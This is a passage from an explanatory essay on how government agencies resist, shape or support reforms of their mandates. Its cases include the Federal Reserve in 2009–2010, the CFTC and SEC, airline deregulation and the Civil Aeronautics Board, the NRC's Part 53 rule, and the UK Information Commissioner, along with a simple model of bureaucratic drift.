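| Federal Reserve | Most consumer rule-writing; consumer examinations of its banks with over $10 billion in assets | Consumer examinations of its smaller banks; new power over large financial firms that aren't banks |
| OCC | Consumer examinations of national banks above the same size; some of its power to displace state law | Consumer examinations of smaller national banks; federal savings institutions |
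| FDIC | Consumer examinations of its banks above the same size | Consumer examinations of its smaller banks; power to wind up large failing financial firms |

Congress also gave the regulators some of the influence Dugan had wanted. A council made up mostly of financial regulators can set aside a bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking or financial system. Part of Bair's offer also became law. The bureau's director sits on the FDIC's board, but the bureau has no board on which the FDIC could sit.

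### The Federal Reserve's campaign to keep small banks, 2010

The Fed faced a second threat in the Senate. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Banking Committee, had first proposed moving all bank supervision to a single new regulator. In January 2010, Bernanke sent him and the committee's senior Republican a paper arguing that the Fed should stay involved. Dodd's bill in March let the Fed supervise the 55 largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks) but took away the rest. It's hard to know how much the paper contributed to the change.

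Staff at the Fed's 12 regional Reserve Banks do much of its supervision. Under Dodd's bill, the Reserve Banks in St. Louis and Kansas City would have had no institutions left to supervise. In his March testimony, *The Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision*, Bernanke (2010) told a House committee why the Fed should keep supervising its roughly 850 state-chartered banks and 5,000 holding companies. He said that supervising banks of all sizes gave the Fed information about the economy that helped it set interest rates.

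Several Reserve Bank presidents then launched what American Banker's *With Senate Vote, Threat to Fed's Oversight Powers Goes by the Wayside* called a "personal and public relations blitz to preserve their turf". They found allies among the banks they supervised. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, lobbied hard, and its president warned of a "central bank of Wall Street". The president of the Dallas Reserve Bank explained the opposition more practically, saying that bankers didn't want new examiners. Some state regulators joined in because they feared that large state-chartered banks would switch to national charters, leaving other banks to pay higher examination fees.

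Two senators worked on a compromise that would have left the Fed its state-chartered banks but moved most of the holding companies to other regulators. The compromise became unnecessary on 12 May, when the Senate voted 90 to 9 for an amendment by Kay Bailey Hutchison and Amy Klobuchar that preserved all of the Fed's existing supervision (Senator Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar Amendment to Support Community Banks in Wall Street Reform Passes*, 2010). A Washington consultant told Lanman and Torres, in *Fed's Comeback 'Punch' Wins Senate Fights on Rates, Oversight*, that the Fed's people "pack a hell of a punch, and they know it". The amendment survived negotiations with the House.

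Some evidence supported Bernanke's argument. In 1999 the economists Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell found that confidential supervisory ratings of banks could improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment. But this shows that the Fed benefits from seeing the ratings, and Congress could have required other supervisors to share them.

In a footnote, Bernanke wrote that without its bank supervision powers, the Fed could not examine several companies that process payments between banks. The Fed supervised these companies because of the kind of charter they held. The administration had already proposed giving the Fed direct authority over important payment systems, which would have solved this problem without leaving thousands of small banks under Fed supervision.

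The Fed's opponents may partly explain why it won this fight but lost most of the earlier one over the consumer agency. Banks fought the consumer agency too, but consumer groups and the administration strongly supported it, and the Fed's record on mortgages was easy to criticise. Few organised groups wanted the Fed to stop supervising small banks, whereas small-bank owners in almost every state wanted it to continue. The House had also passed a bill that preserved this role, so the Fed only needed to persuade the Senate. Two contests are too few to separate these explanations.

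### Committee allies: the SEC and the CFTC

An agency may not need to campaign if a powerful committee has its own reasons to protect it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stocks and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. Many countries give both jobs to one regulator.

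Futures trading in the United States developed around grain, and the CFTC's predecessor was part of the Agriculture Department. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, the House and Senate agriculture committees kept responsibility for it. Farm products now account for a small part of futures trading, and some of the largest contracts track share prices or interest rates. The SEC, by contrast, answers to the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee.

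The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) have had trouble with their overlapping jurisdictions for decades. In the early 1980s their chairs negotiated a division of jurisdiction, which Congress wrote into law. In 1990 the Treasury tried to move oversight of stock-index futures to the SEC and failed. The Treasury's 2008 plan for financial regulation recommended merging the agencies, and later that year the SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, supported a merger. Downs's theory predicts that officials will welcome a merger if they expect their agency to absorb the other, and the SEC was much larger than the CFTC. Cox could also cite the financial crisis, which was exposing gaps between regulators.

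In 2009 the Obama administration asked the agencies to harmonise their rules but did not propose a merger. Representatives Barney Frank and Michael Capuano introduced a merger bill in 2012, but it did not become law. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that his agency was focusing on harmonisation and that a merger was up to Congress and the president.

The agriculture committees would probably lose their role if Congress merged the agencies, because a single financial regulator would fit more naturally under the finance committees. Agriculture committee members would then lose influence over a large industry, along with the attention and campaign donations that come with it. A committee with jurisdiction over a bill can usually stop it by not acting on it, so opponents of a merger seldom need to win a floor vote.

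They can also argue on the merits that an agency preoccupied with Wall Street might neglect the farmers and grain merchants who use futures to protect themselves against price changes. But that argument supports a specialist division within a merged agency about as well as it supports a separate commission.

Most merger bills have died without a vote, so the committees' role is partly an inference from their incentives. Later legislation supports that inference. When Congress brought swaps, another kind of financial contract, under regulation in 2010, it split them between the CFTC and the SEC according to what each contract was based on. In 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, a digital assets bill that the agriculture and financial services committees had both worked on. It also divided responsibility between the two agencies.

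### Legal limits on lobbying by agencies

Section 1913 of Title 18 of the US Code, which dates from 1919, bars officials from spending money appropriated by Congress to influence legislators on any law or policy without Congress's express authorisation. But it lets officials answer a legislator's request and send Congress, through official channels, proposals they consider necessary for their work, so the testimony of 2009 was lawful.

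The Justice Department reads the ban narrowly. In a 1989 opinion, it concluded that the law covers substantial "grass roots" campaigns, in which an agency spends public money urging citizens to pressure Congress, but does not stop officials from contacting legislators directly. Congress replaced the criminal penalties with civil fines in 2002, and there is no well-known case of anyone being punished under either version.

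Annual spending laws add similar bans, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), interprets them. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken these bans while promoting a rule on water pollution, by linking to campaign groups' web pages that urged readers to contact Congress. The GAO can publish such findings and ask the agency to report the violation, but it cannot prosecute anyone.

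These laws leave large gaps. An official can suggest that a friendly legislator ask for the agency's views. Community bankers can run a public campaign that an agency is barred from running. The Fed pays its expenses from its earnings, so a ban on spending appropriated money doesn't obviously apply to its Reserve Bank presidents. The ban also doesn't stop a state agency from spending state money to lobby Congress, as California's privacy regulator has done.

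Britain relies more on the duties of civil servants. Under the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance on select committees, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. An official who argued publicly against the government's plans, as Duke did, would be breaking the rules. The Civil Service Code also forbids officials to frustrate a policy by declining to carry it out, conduct that section 1913 does not address.

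Some of Britain's most important regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, are outside the civil service, so their leaders have more freedom than civil servants to disagree with ministers. It would be difficult to take this freedom away without also losing the advice legislators need from them.

### Once the reform is law

A statute usually leaves details to the agency, which must write regulations before much can change. The agency decides what vague terms mean, what evidence firms must provide and how many staff to assign to the work. It also controls the pace unless Congress sets a deadline, and agencies often miss these deadlines.

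An agency can be slow to implement a reform even when it doesn't oppose it. The Dodd-Frank Act required the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to collect data on lending to small businesses. The bureau issued its final rule in 2023, almost 13 years later, after advocates had sued over the delay. It had no obvious reason to resist a law that expanded its work, but it had many other rules to write, and lenders complained about the burden.

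Federal agencies rarely sue over changes to their own mandates, because the Justice Department conducts most of the government's litigation and defends federal statutes. State regulators have more freedom to sue. New York's financial regulator sued the OCC over its plan to offer financial technology firms national bank charters, which would have freed them from many state laws. A district court agreed with the state regulator in 2019, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because no firm had yet applied for a charter of the kind that would harm the state. A regulator that sues early may therefore lose without a ruling on whether it was right.

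### A model of bureaucratic drift

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what legislators intended a law to do and what the agency does with it. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed the problem in 1987. A simple model shows why legislators sometimes can't correct drift even when they can see it.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly an agency licenses an industry. The existing policy is 10. The legislature's ideal is 3, the president's is 7 and the agency's is 9, and each prefers policies closer to its own ideal.

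The legislature passes a reform that sets the policy at 4. The president is willing to sign it because 4 and 10 are equally far from 7. He would veto anything lower, so 4 is the best the legislature can get.

The agency then implements the law at 7, which is exactly what the president wants. The legislature would like to pass a new bill to restore 4, but the president would veto it. He accepted 4 when the alternative was 10, but now the alternative is 7.

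The agency would prefer 9, but the legislature would replace that policy. At 9 the policy is two points from the president's ideal, so he would sign any bill between 5 and 9, and the legislature would choose 5.

| Agency implements | Bills the president would accept | Legislature's best response | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 to 9 | Pass 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | Pass 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Only 7 | Do nothing | 7 |
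| 6 | 6 to 8 | Do nothing | 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 10 | Do nothing | 4 |

So the agency chooses 7, which is three points stricter than the statute. This result depends on several assumptions.

In the model, the legislature can't override a veto, but in the United States two-thirds of each chamber can. Suppose the member whose vote would complete the two-thirds prefers a policy of 5. That member would vote to correct any policy above 5, so 5 becomes the strictest policy the agency can sustain.

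It also leaves out the courts. If someone sues and a judge enforces the statute exactly, the policy returns to 4, but if the wording permits anything from 3 to 5, the agency can stay at 5. The Supreme Court made drift somewhat riskier in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But lawsuits take time, and it is easier to challenge a rule that an agency has issued than its failure to issue one.

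Budget sanctions would help the legislature because an agency needs money every year. Drifting from 4 to 7 brings the agency three points closer to its ideal. If the legislature can credibly threaten a cut that the agency considers worse than losing those three points, the agency will stay at 4. It will accept a smaller cut and drift. But legislators may hesitate to cut the budget of an agency whose work their voters need.

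A friendly committee can make drift worse. Suppose the agency's ideal policy is 9, the committee's is 8, and the full legislature's is 5. The committee can block any bill to correct the agency, but the legislature can amend any bill the committee releases. If the agency implements 9, the committee does nothing, because 9 is only one point from its ideal and the legislature would change the policy to 5, which is three points away. The agency therefore gets its ideal policy. In this model, the support of a committee like the agriculture committees could help an agency more than the president's support.

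The president's ideal can also change, most obviously after an election. If a new president's ideal is 3, he and the legislature agree, and the agency can't sustain anything stricter.

### The NRC's rule for advanced reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. It developed its licensing rules mainly for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and those rules suit some newer designs badly. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, required the NRC to create a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027 that developers of advanced reactors could choose to use. The bill had sponsors from both parties and overwhelming support in Congress, according to Nucleation Capital (2026), an investment firm.

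The reform affected what Wilson would call the NRC's critical task, reviewing reactor safety, but not its jurisdiction. Congress let the NRC decide most of what the new framework, Part 53, would require.

In 2023, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft of more than 1,000 pages that offered developers two routes. Under Framework A, a developer would build its safety case around a detailed estimate of the probability and consequences of accidents. Framework B was closer to the existing rules.

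The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, complained that the staff had carried over too much of the old system. Industry groups objected to several requirements they thought went beyond the old system. If these critics were right, few developers would choose the new route, and the NRC would have complied with the law without changing much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, worried instead that the new approach would weaken protections.

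The staff said the draft was long because it covered a plant's whole life, from design to decommissioning, and because they had added Framework B for some developers who wanted an alternative to the probability-based route. In March 2024 the commissioners told them to remove Framework B and to stop making numerical targets for public health risk a mandatory standard. The NRC published the revised proposal that October.

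In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The commission approved the final version of Part 53 on 25 March 2026, while that revision was under way, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, call Part 53 the first rewrite of the licensing rules in three decades. Ho Nieh of the NRC defended the rule as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks that are no longer needed today" (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*).

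The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, more than seven years after the act but about 20 months before the deadline, so it's a poor example of an agency defying Congress by delay. The 2023 draft is better evidence of drift, though the commissioners changed it before the public proposal. The staff may simply have been cautious, since people blame a safety regulator much more readily for an accident than for a reactor that nobody built.

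Part 53 also fits the model only loosely, because the commissioners had made important changes more than a year before the executive order. The order brought the president's position closer to that of legislators who wanted faster licensing, which under the model should have left the NRC less room to resist.

Part 53 remains optional, so developers can still apply under the older rules. Its practical effect will depend on how many developers choose it and how much the wider revision changes the alternatives.

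## How often agencies resist, and when they support reform

The Federal Reserve's campaigns of 2009 and 2010 are roughly what most theories of bureaucracy predict. The behavior of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) is much harder to explain. The board decided which interstate routes US airlines could fly and what they could charge, and in the late 1970s it supported a law that took those powers away and then closed the board.

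### The Civil Aeronautics Board and airline deregulation

Congress created the CAB in 1938 with the support of the existing airlines, one of whose executives asked for protection from "destructive competition". John Robson, who later chaired the board, recalled in the magazine *Regulation* (1998) that the board once took eight years to let Continental Airlines fly between San Diego and Denver. By the early 1970s, according to Noll and Owen's *What Makes Reform Happen?*, the board was refusing even to process applications from new airlines. It also tried to get airlines to agree to cut services, and it regulated how much meat they could put in a sandwich.

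The board had no power over flights within a single state, so those flights showed what fares were like without it. In *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), a published debate, Senator Edward Kennedy compared two routes. The 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32 on an airline outside the board's control, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56 on an airline under its control, or twice as much per mile.

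Under Robert Timm, whom President Nixon made chairman, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) raised fares, restricted charter flights and stopped awarding new routes. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board in early 1975. According to a Hoover Institution history, only the airlines and the board defended the existing system at the hearings.

President Ford replaced Timm with Robson that year. In October, the presidential adviser MacAvoy (1975) sent the White House counsel an article by the journalist Louis Kohlmeier describing an "about-face" by the board, which was opening routes to more competition, relaxing its charter policy and rejecting fare increases. Timm, who had stayed on as an ordinary member, was the only one to dissent. In July, a group that the board had asked to study its work had recommended removing the legal controls on entry, exit and fares over three to five years.

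In April 1976, the CAB announced unanimously that it supported deregulation. Robson later called this the watershed and said that it triggered the board's abolition. But that month, according to Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily History*, he said that controls should fall substantially but gradually, and that Ford's bill proposed "too much change in too short a time". The CAB then drafted its own, more limited bill, which reached Congress in June, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. So the board at first gave conditional support to losing some of its powers, which is much less surprising than supporting its own closure.

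The bills under discussion in 1977 would have kept the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, claimed that their drafters admitted the bills would require a larger CAB staff and budget. Casey opposed the reform and had reason to make it sound bureaucratic, but if he was right, an official who cared only about next year's budget could have supported it.

President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1977. Under Kahn, the CAB let in new low-price airlines and gave the established ones many more routes. By 1978 it was promoting its own closure, according to *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine, 1981). Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. The act ended the board's control over entry and fares by 1983 and set its closure for 1985.

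GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that Congress still needed to pass legislation to transfer some of the board's duties. When the board closed at the end of 1984, the Transportation Department took over most of its remaining work, including subsidies for flights to small towns.

### Did the board change its mind, or did presidents change its leaders?

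The standard account of these events is Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), which covers airlines, trucking and telecommunications. They asked why the regulatory commissions took the initiative in deregulation when most people expected them to obstruct it. McDonnell summarises their answer in *What caused airline deregulation*. Congressional hearings embarrassed the regulators, and presidents appointed people who were open to reform. These appointees used economists' research to loosen the rules under existing law, and the results helped persuade Congress to change the law.

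That account gives new leaders a large role, but Derthick and Quirk also found people inside the CAB who had changed their minds. One was Michael Roach, a lawyer who joined in 1967. His superiors would tell him which airline had won a route and leave him to invent the reasons. The board once published his reasons word for word, and he came to think the whole process was indefensible. Another was Roy Pulsifer, an assistant director who changed his mind because of the economics literature. He led the 1975 study group and picked its members, including Lucile Keyes, an economist who had criticised the entry controls as early as 1949.

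The chairmen don't seem to have arrived as committed deregulators either. Robson said he had held few views on airline policy but had looked for a post where he could change something. According to Altshuler in *The politics of deregulation*, Kahn came to make regulation more efficient and decided within a year that this was impossible.

Levine goes further, arguing that unusual leaders can't explain the board's conduct. Robson and Marvin Cohen, who succeeded Kahn, were practising lawyers with fairly typical backgrounds for regulators, and other members and staff also supported the change. Levine asks how robust a theory of agency behaviour can be if an entire agency can contradict it for four years. This is a good objection to theories in which an agency acts the same way whoever runs it. But Levine worked for the CAB under Kahn, as Noll and Owen mention, and both he and Robson had some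 reason to present deregulation as a triumph of evidence over self-interest.

The timing suggests that the leaders mattered more. Noll and Owen date the internal criticism to the mid-1960s, so it had gone on for about ten years with little effect on policy. The board reversed itself within months of Timm losing the chair, though many of the staff stayed the same. The April 1976 vote was unanimous partly because Timm had left the board by then.

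The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways and trucking, is a useful comparison with the CAB because it faced the same presidents and much the same criticism from economists. In 1975, while the CAB was changing course, the ICC was leading the fight against Ford's plan to deregulate the railways. It began to relax its control of trucking later in the decade, after Carter made Daniel O'Neal chairman in 1977 and then added more reformers. O'Neal had been a commissioner since 1973, so he was an incumbent who changed position. Congress deregulated much of trucking and rail in 1980. The next year, President Reagan appointed Reese Taylor, who was more sympathetic to the established truckers, and the commission's policy again followed its chairman as it slowed deregulation. Congress abolished the ICC in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board.

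On this evidence, the appointments were probably necessary. But neither Robson nor Kahn faced a united and hostile staff. The doubters on the staff made their job much easier, because a new chairman who wants to dismantle an agency needs people who know how it works.

The board also had little to gain by resisting once Congress and the White House agreed. In the model of bureaucratic drift, an agency can stray from the law only while the politicians who oversee it disagree about correcting it. Kennedy, Ford and Carter all wanted more competition in air travel, and Altshuler adds that inflation made almost any promise of lower prices attractive to politicians. Mahoney argues in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* that the main cause was changes to Congress's internal organisation, which made it worse at supplying regulation that protects cartels. If he is right, the CAB's shift to supporting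 reform helped, but some version of the reform might have passed without it.

Self-interest may also explain more of the board's conduct than its admirers acknowledge. Noll and Owen point out that a major reform creates demand for executives who understand it, and that Levine and his colleague Darius Gaskins both became executives of firms they had once regulated. Kahn could return to his university. These options fit Dunleavy's idea that senior officials resist abolition less if they have good jobs to go to. But Levine says that many of the others had no assured fallback, and they supported the reform as well.

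### What survival rates can and can't show

Because a study of one agency can't show how common these responses are, several scholars have counted how many agencies survive. They reasonably assume that if agencies defend themselves well, few will cease to exist.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) is the best-known count of how many government agencies survive. He listed the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies, 148 had survived and 27 (about 15%) had gone. That seemed to confirm the popular belief that government agencies last for ever.

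The political scientist David Lewis got a very different result in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004). He used an official directory to list 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them, or 59%, had ended. The median agency had lasted ten years.

Much of the gap comes from which agencies they counted. An agency founded in 1935 and closed in 1945 appears in neither of Kaufman's lists, so his method misses short-lived agencies. Those that existed in 1923 had also survived their early years, when closure may be more likely. Lewis followed agencies from their founding, so he counted the short-lived ones, the shortest of which lasted about five weeks. He also included bodies outside the executive departments.

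They also defined the end of an agency differently. Lewis wanted to know whether politicians can make an agency's original design last, so he counted a significant reorganisation as a termination, but not a simple renaming or transfer. He counted four terminations when the government closed four smaller narcotics agencies and created the Drug Enforcement Administration, even though the change gave people who wanted strict drug enforcement a stronger agency. He adds that the functions of a terminated agency almost always pass to another one.

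In Britain, ministers can close many agencies without a new law, which should make those agencies less secure. Oliver James and colleagues tested this in *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), which follows the executive agencies that British departments set up to run services between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies did no better than their predecessors. Agencies that relied less on direct government funding were somewhat safer.

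These studies provide much more evidence about politicians than about resistance. Lewis found that agencies last longer if Congress has insulated them from the president, for instance by giving their heads fixed terms. He argues that such agencies produce policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. If he is right, they survive because the politicians who oversee them are satisfied, and they may never have had to defend themselves. Lewis assumed this closeness to Congress because no good measure of it exists across agencies. He partly tested the idea by checking whether a change of political control made closures more likely, and found that it did.

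An agency can fight hard and lose, or survive because nobody proposed to abolish it, so a count of closures doesn't measure resistance. The Civil Aeronautics Board counts as a termination although its leaders had asked for one, and an agency that had fought its closure would be counted the same way. The count also leaves out proposals that agencies defeated before a vote. To measure resistance, a study would have to start from a list of proposed reforms and record how each agency responded.

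Survival data also miss milder reforms. The Fed lost most of its authority to write consumer rules in 2010, and the CFTC has gained and lost jurisdiction for decades, but both would appear in these data as surviving agencies.

### When agencies claim, share or decline territory

Detailed studies of individual agencies reveal more about their motives. In 2010, the political scientist Moshe Maor examined how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to claim authority over products at the edge of its remit. Maor explains the FDA's choices by its reputation, since an agency that simply wanted more territory would claim every product it could. A regulator known for protecting public health has reason to claim a product if people will blame it for any harm, and reason not to if it expects to regulate the product badly.

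The FDA's position on tobacco shows how much such a judgement can change. For decades the agency said it had no general authority over cigarettes. In 1996, under a commissioner who had made smoking a priority, it claimed that authority. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009. The FDA had many earlier opportunities to make the claim, so a constant desire for more authority can't explain why it waited. A change of leader might explain the timing just as well as reputation does.

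Madalina Busuioc's *Friend or foe?* (2016) compares how national authorities work with two European Union agencies, Europol, which supports police forces, and Frontex, which supports border guards. Both agencies depend on cooperation from national bodies that could see them as rivals. Busuioc found that police forces were much more reluctant to cooperate than border authorities. A police force builds its reputation on solving cases, and information about those cases is its most valuable resource, so sharing it risks letting someone else take the credit. Border authorities had less to lose, and joint operations brought them extra help.

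Eva Heims (2019) found that protecting turf can even be a reason to cooperate. She studied national regulators who do much of the work of EU regulation alongside their counterparts from other countries. To protect their turf, they took part readily where the joint work helped them do their own jobs and strengthened their position at home, and held back where it didn't.

All three scholars chose a few agencies to study closely, so their work can't show how often agencies behave in these ways. It suggests that officials consider whether a reform will take away the work they are known for and whether someone else will get the credit, as well as whether their agency will lose jurisdiction. An agency may therefore oppose a reform that expands its jurisdiction or support one that makes it share jurisdiction.

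### The UK Information Commissioner, 2021–2025

The terms of a reform can matter more than its size. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including against the government. Until recently the law gave its powers to one person, the Information Commissioner. In September 2021, ministers proposed in a consultation, *Data: a new direction*, to replace the single commissioner with a chair, a chief executive and a board. They also proposed new duties on growth, innovation and competition, and powers for the Secretary of State to approve important ICO guidance and for ministers to appoint the chief executive.

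The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, replied in October. She broadly supported the new structure, though it would abolish her own post. But she had strong concerns about letting ministers approve guidance and choose the chief executive, because the ICO has to hold the government to account.

Wilson's theory fits this well. Denham was relaxed about the reorganisation but alarmed by the new constraints from political superiors. By the check suggested earlier, her objections look somewhat self-interested, since she most firmly opposed the provisions that limited the ICO. But they were also sound, because a minister whose department is under investigation shouldn't be able to block the investigator's guidance. The European Commission had reason to agree, because it allows personal data to flow freely to Britain only while British protection is adequate, and it treats an independent regulator as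 part of that protection.

In June 2022, the government gave up its plan to appoint the chief executive. John Edwards, who had succeeded Denham in January, said he was pleased that ministers had listened to the concerns about independence. The concession was partial, because the bill they introduced that summer still gave the Secretary of State the power to approve the ICO's statutory codes of practice. Ministers later weakened that power. A second version of the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

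The new Labour government introduced its own bill that October. The bill kept the board but left out both ministerial control over codes and an earlier plan for ministers to set the regulator's strategic priorities. Edwards welcomed it. It became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and provides for an Information Commission to replace the commissioner.

The ICO, like the CAB, changed leaders, but the terms of the reform probably explain its response better than the change of commissioner does. Denham had already accepted the board in 2021, and Edwards became more positive as ministers removed the provisions Denham had opposed. The ICO also gave up very little, because its staff and functions were to move to the new body and the abolition was mostly a change of legal form.

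It is less clear how much the mission mattered. The act also relaxes some limits on automated decisions about people, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, opposed it partly for that reason. Officials who cared only about strong privacy rights might have fought the act harder. The ICO may have thought the relaxed rules were good enough, or it may have been more willing to compromise on other people's protections than on its own independence, and its public statements are consistent with either explanation.

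### The CFTC and private derivatives, 1998

Evidence that an agency is defending its turf doesn't show whether it is right. In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a paper on over-the-counter derivatives. These are contracts, such as swaps, that banks and investors agree privately instead of trading on an exchange. The CFTC had exempted many of them from most of its rules in 1993. In the paper, it asked whether the market had changed enough to need new rules on matters such as disclosure, record-keeping and capital, but proposed none.

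The Treasury Secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC announced the same day that they had "grave concerns". They had a serious legal argument. American law generally banned futures contracts traded outside an exchange. If the CFTC even implied that some swaps were futures, the losing side of an existing swap might claim that the contract was void and refuse to pay, which could be costly in a market of that size.

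Both sides also had jurisdiction at stake. New rules would have expanded the CFTC's role. A few months earlier, the SEC had proposed its own lighter rules for some derivatives dealers, which the CFTC saw as an intrusion. There was some evidence for calling Born's paper a turf grab, and for saying much the same of her opponents.

In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. Born had worried about this kind of danger. The next month, Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on these contracts for about half a year.

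Born left in 1999. That November her successor, William Rainer, joined the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC in recommending that Congress exclude many of the contracts from the CFTC's jurisdiction. Congress did so in December 2000. The CFTC, like the CAB, came to support a limit on its own powers after a change of chair, but this time the reform turned out badly.

In January 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to find the causes of the 2008 crisis, called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, contracts that protected buyers against losses on mortgage securities, without setting aside enough money to pay. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, and one of them, Peter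 Wallison, blamed government housing policy instead.

The majority's finding supports Born's concern more than any particular remedy, because the majority criticised a law that ruled out regulation, and her paper hadn't said what the regulation should be. The CFTC was a small agency and the market in credit default swaps was still young, so nobody can know whether the agency's rules would have covered AIG's contracts or whether it could have enforced them. But Born had asked a reasonable question about a real risk, and Congress stopped her agency from acting on the answers.

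### The conditions for support, and how selective the evidence is

The condition with the most evidence behind it is a change of leader. New leaders arrived before the reversals at the CAB and the CFTC, and the ICC's trucking policy moved toward and away from reform as its chairmen changed. Presidents chose most of these leaders partly for their views, so the results weren't simply the agencies' independent judgement. A new chair's endorsement may reflect the president's views more than the reform's merits. Support from long-serving staff such as Pulsifer, who reached his view before it was fashionable, is better evidence that the reform is sound.

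The terms of a reform also affect how agencies respond. The ICO accepted its own replacement once ministers had dropped most of the controls it feared, and the regulators Heims studied cooperated where doing so strengthened their position at home. This evidence is weaker, because the ICO is one agency and Heims studied only a few. Both cases also involved modest losses, so they give little reason to expect an agency to accept the end of its work because the new body has a well-designed board.

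Agreement among the political principals probably also helps, though its effect is hard to separate from that of appointments, since principals who agree on a reform tend to appoint people who agree with them. An agency may still resist, as the Fed did in 2009 when it kept arguing for its consumer powers even though the administration and the leaders of the main committees wanted to move them.

These cases don't show how often agencies resist reform. Scholars write about the CAB because it surprised them, and about the CFTC in 1998 because of the financial crisis ten years later. Derthick and Quirk set out mainly to explain successful deregulation, so they were likely to miss commissions that blocked it. Even in their successful cases, agencies didn't always accept reform voluntarily. The Federal Communications Commission tried to stop a new competitor to AT&T's long-distance telephone service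 in the 1970s, and according to Altshuler, the courts pushed it back towards competition.

Histories of reform can make agency resistance look more common than it is. Suppose that legislators propose 100 changes to agencies' mandates, and that the agencies accept 70 without comment, bargain over 20 and fight ten. Historians would write about the ten, and perhaps about one agency that asked to be abolished, so their readers would conclude that agencies nearly always resist. Resistance could also be much more common than the public record shows, because an agency that kills a proposal in private leaves no public dispute to study.

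## When an agency depends on the firms it regulates

The regulators discussed so far depended mainly on legislators and presidents for their money and powers. Some regulators also depend on the firms they oversee, so a reform aimed at those firms can damage the regulator even if legislators never meant to change its mandate.

### Money, information and subject matter

Many regulators fund their work with fees or levies on the firms they oversee. If a firm closes or moves to another regulator, the agency loses that income unless it can charge the remaining firms more or persuade the legislature to make up the difference. The loss hardly matters when the firm is one of a thousand, but an agency that gets a seventh of its budget from one firm could have to lay off staff if that firm left.

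An agency can also depend on firms for information. Inspectors often need a company's staff to explain how its systems work. Legal powers to demand documents help, but inspectors have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it. A body that relies on voluntary access, as some AI oversight bodies do, is in a weaker position because a firm can stop cooperating. The body may oppose a reform that would antagonise firms, such as a duty to publish what they tell it, because it expects them to share less afterwards.

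Finally, an agency needs something to regulate. A ban on greyhound racing would end the work of the sport's regulator, even if taxpayers funded the agency in full and its inspectors could enter every kennel. This dependence is strongest in agencies with a narrow remit, whereas a food regulator would have plenty of other work if every sugar refinery closed.

A reform can reduce one form of dependence and leave the others unchanged. If legislators replaced a levy on racetracks with a grant from general taxation, the racing regulator would no longer lose income when a few tracks closed, but a ban on racing would threaten it as much as before.

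Dependence differs from capture, because a regulator can need firms to exist and to stay under its authority without favouring them in its decisions. The racing regulator could fine trainers, close dangerous tracks and publish injury figures, and still oppose a ban on the sport. It might be strict because a scandal could lead to a ban. Firms can also capture an agency that doesn't depend on them for money, for example by offering its officials jobs.

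Capture and dependence predict different behavior when the interests of the firms and the agency diverge. If the firms ask legislators to move them to another regulator, a captured agency should accept the move and a dependent one should resist it. If legislators propose larger fines, a captured agency should object, but an agency that is only dependent has little reason to unless the fines could put firms out of business or drive them to another regulator.

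### The Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

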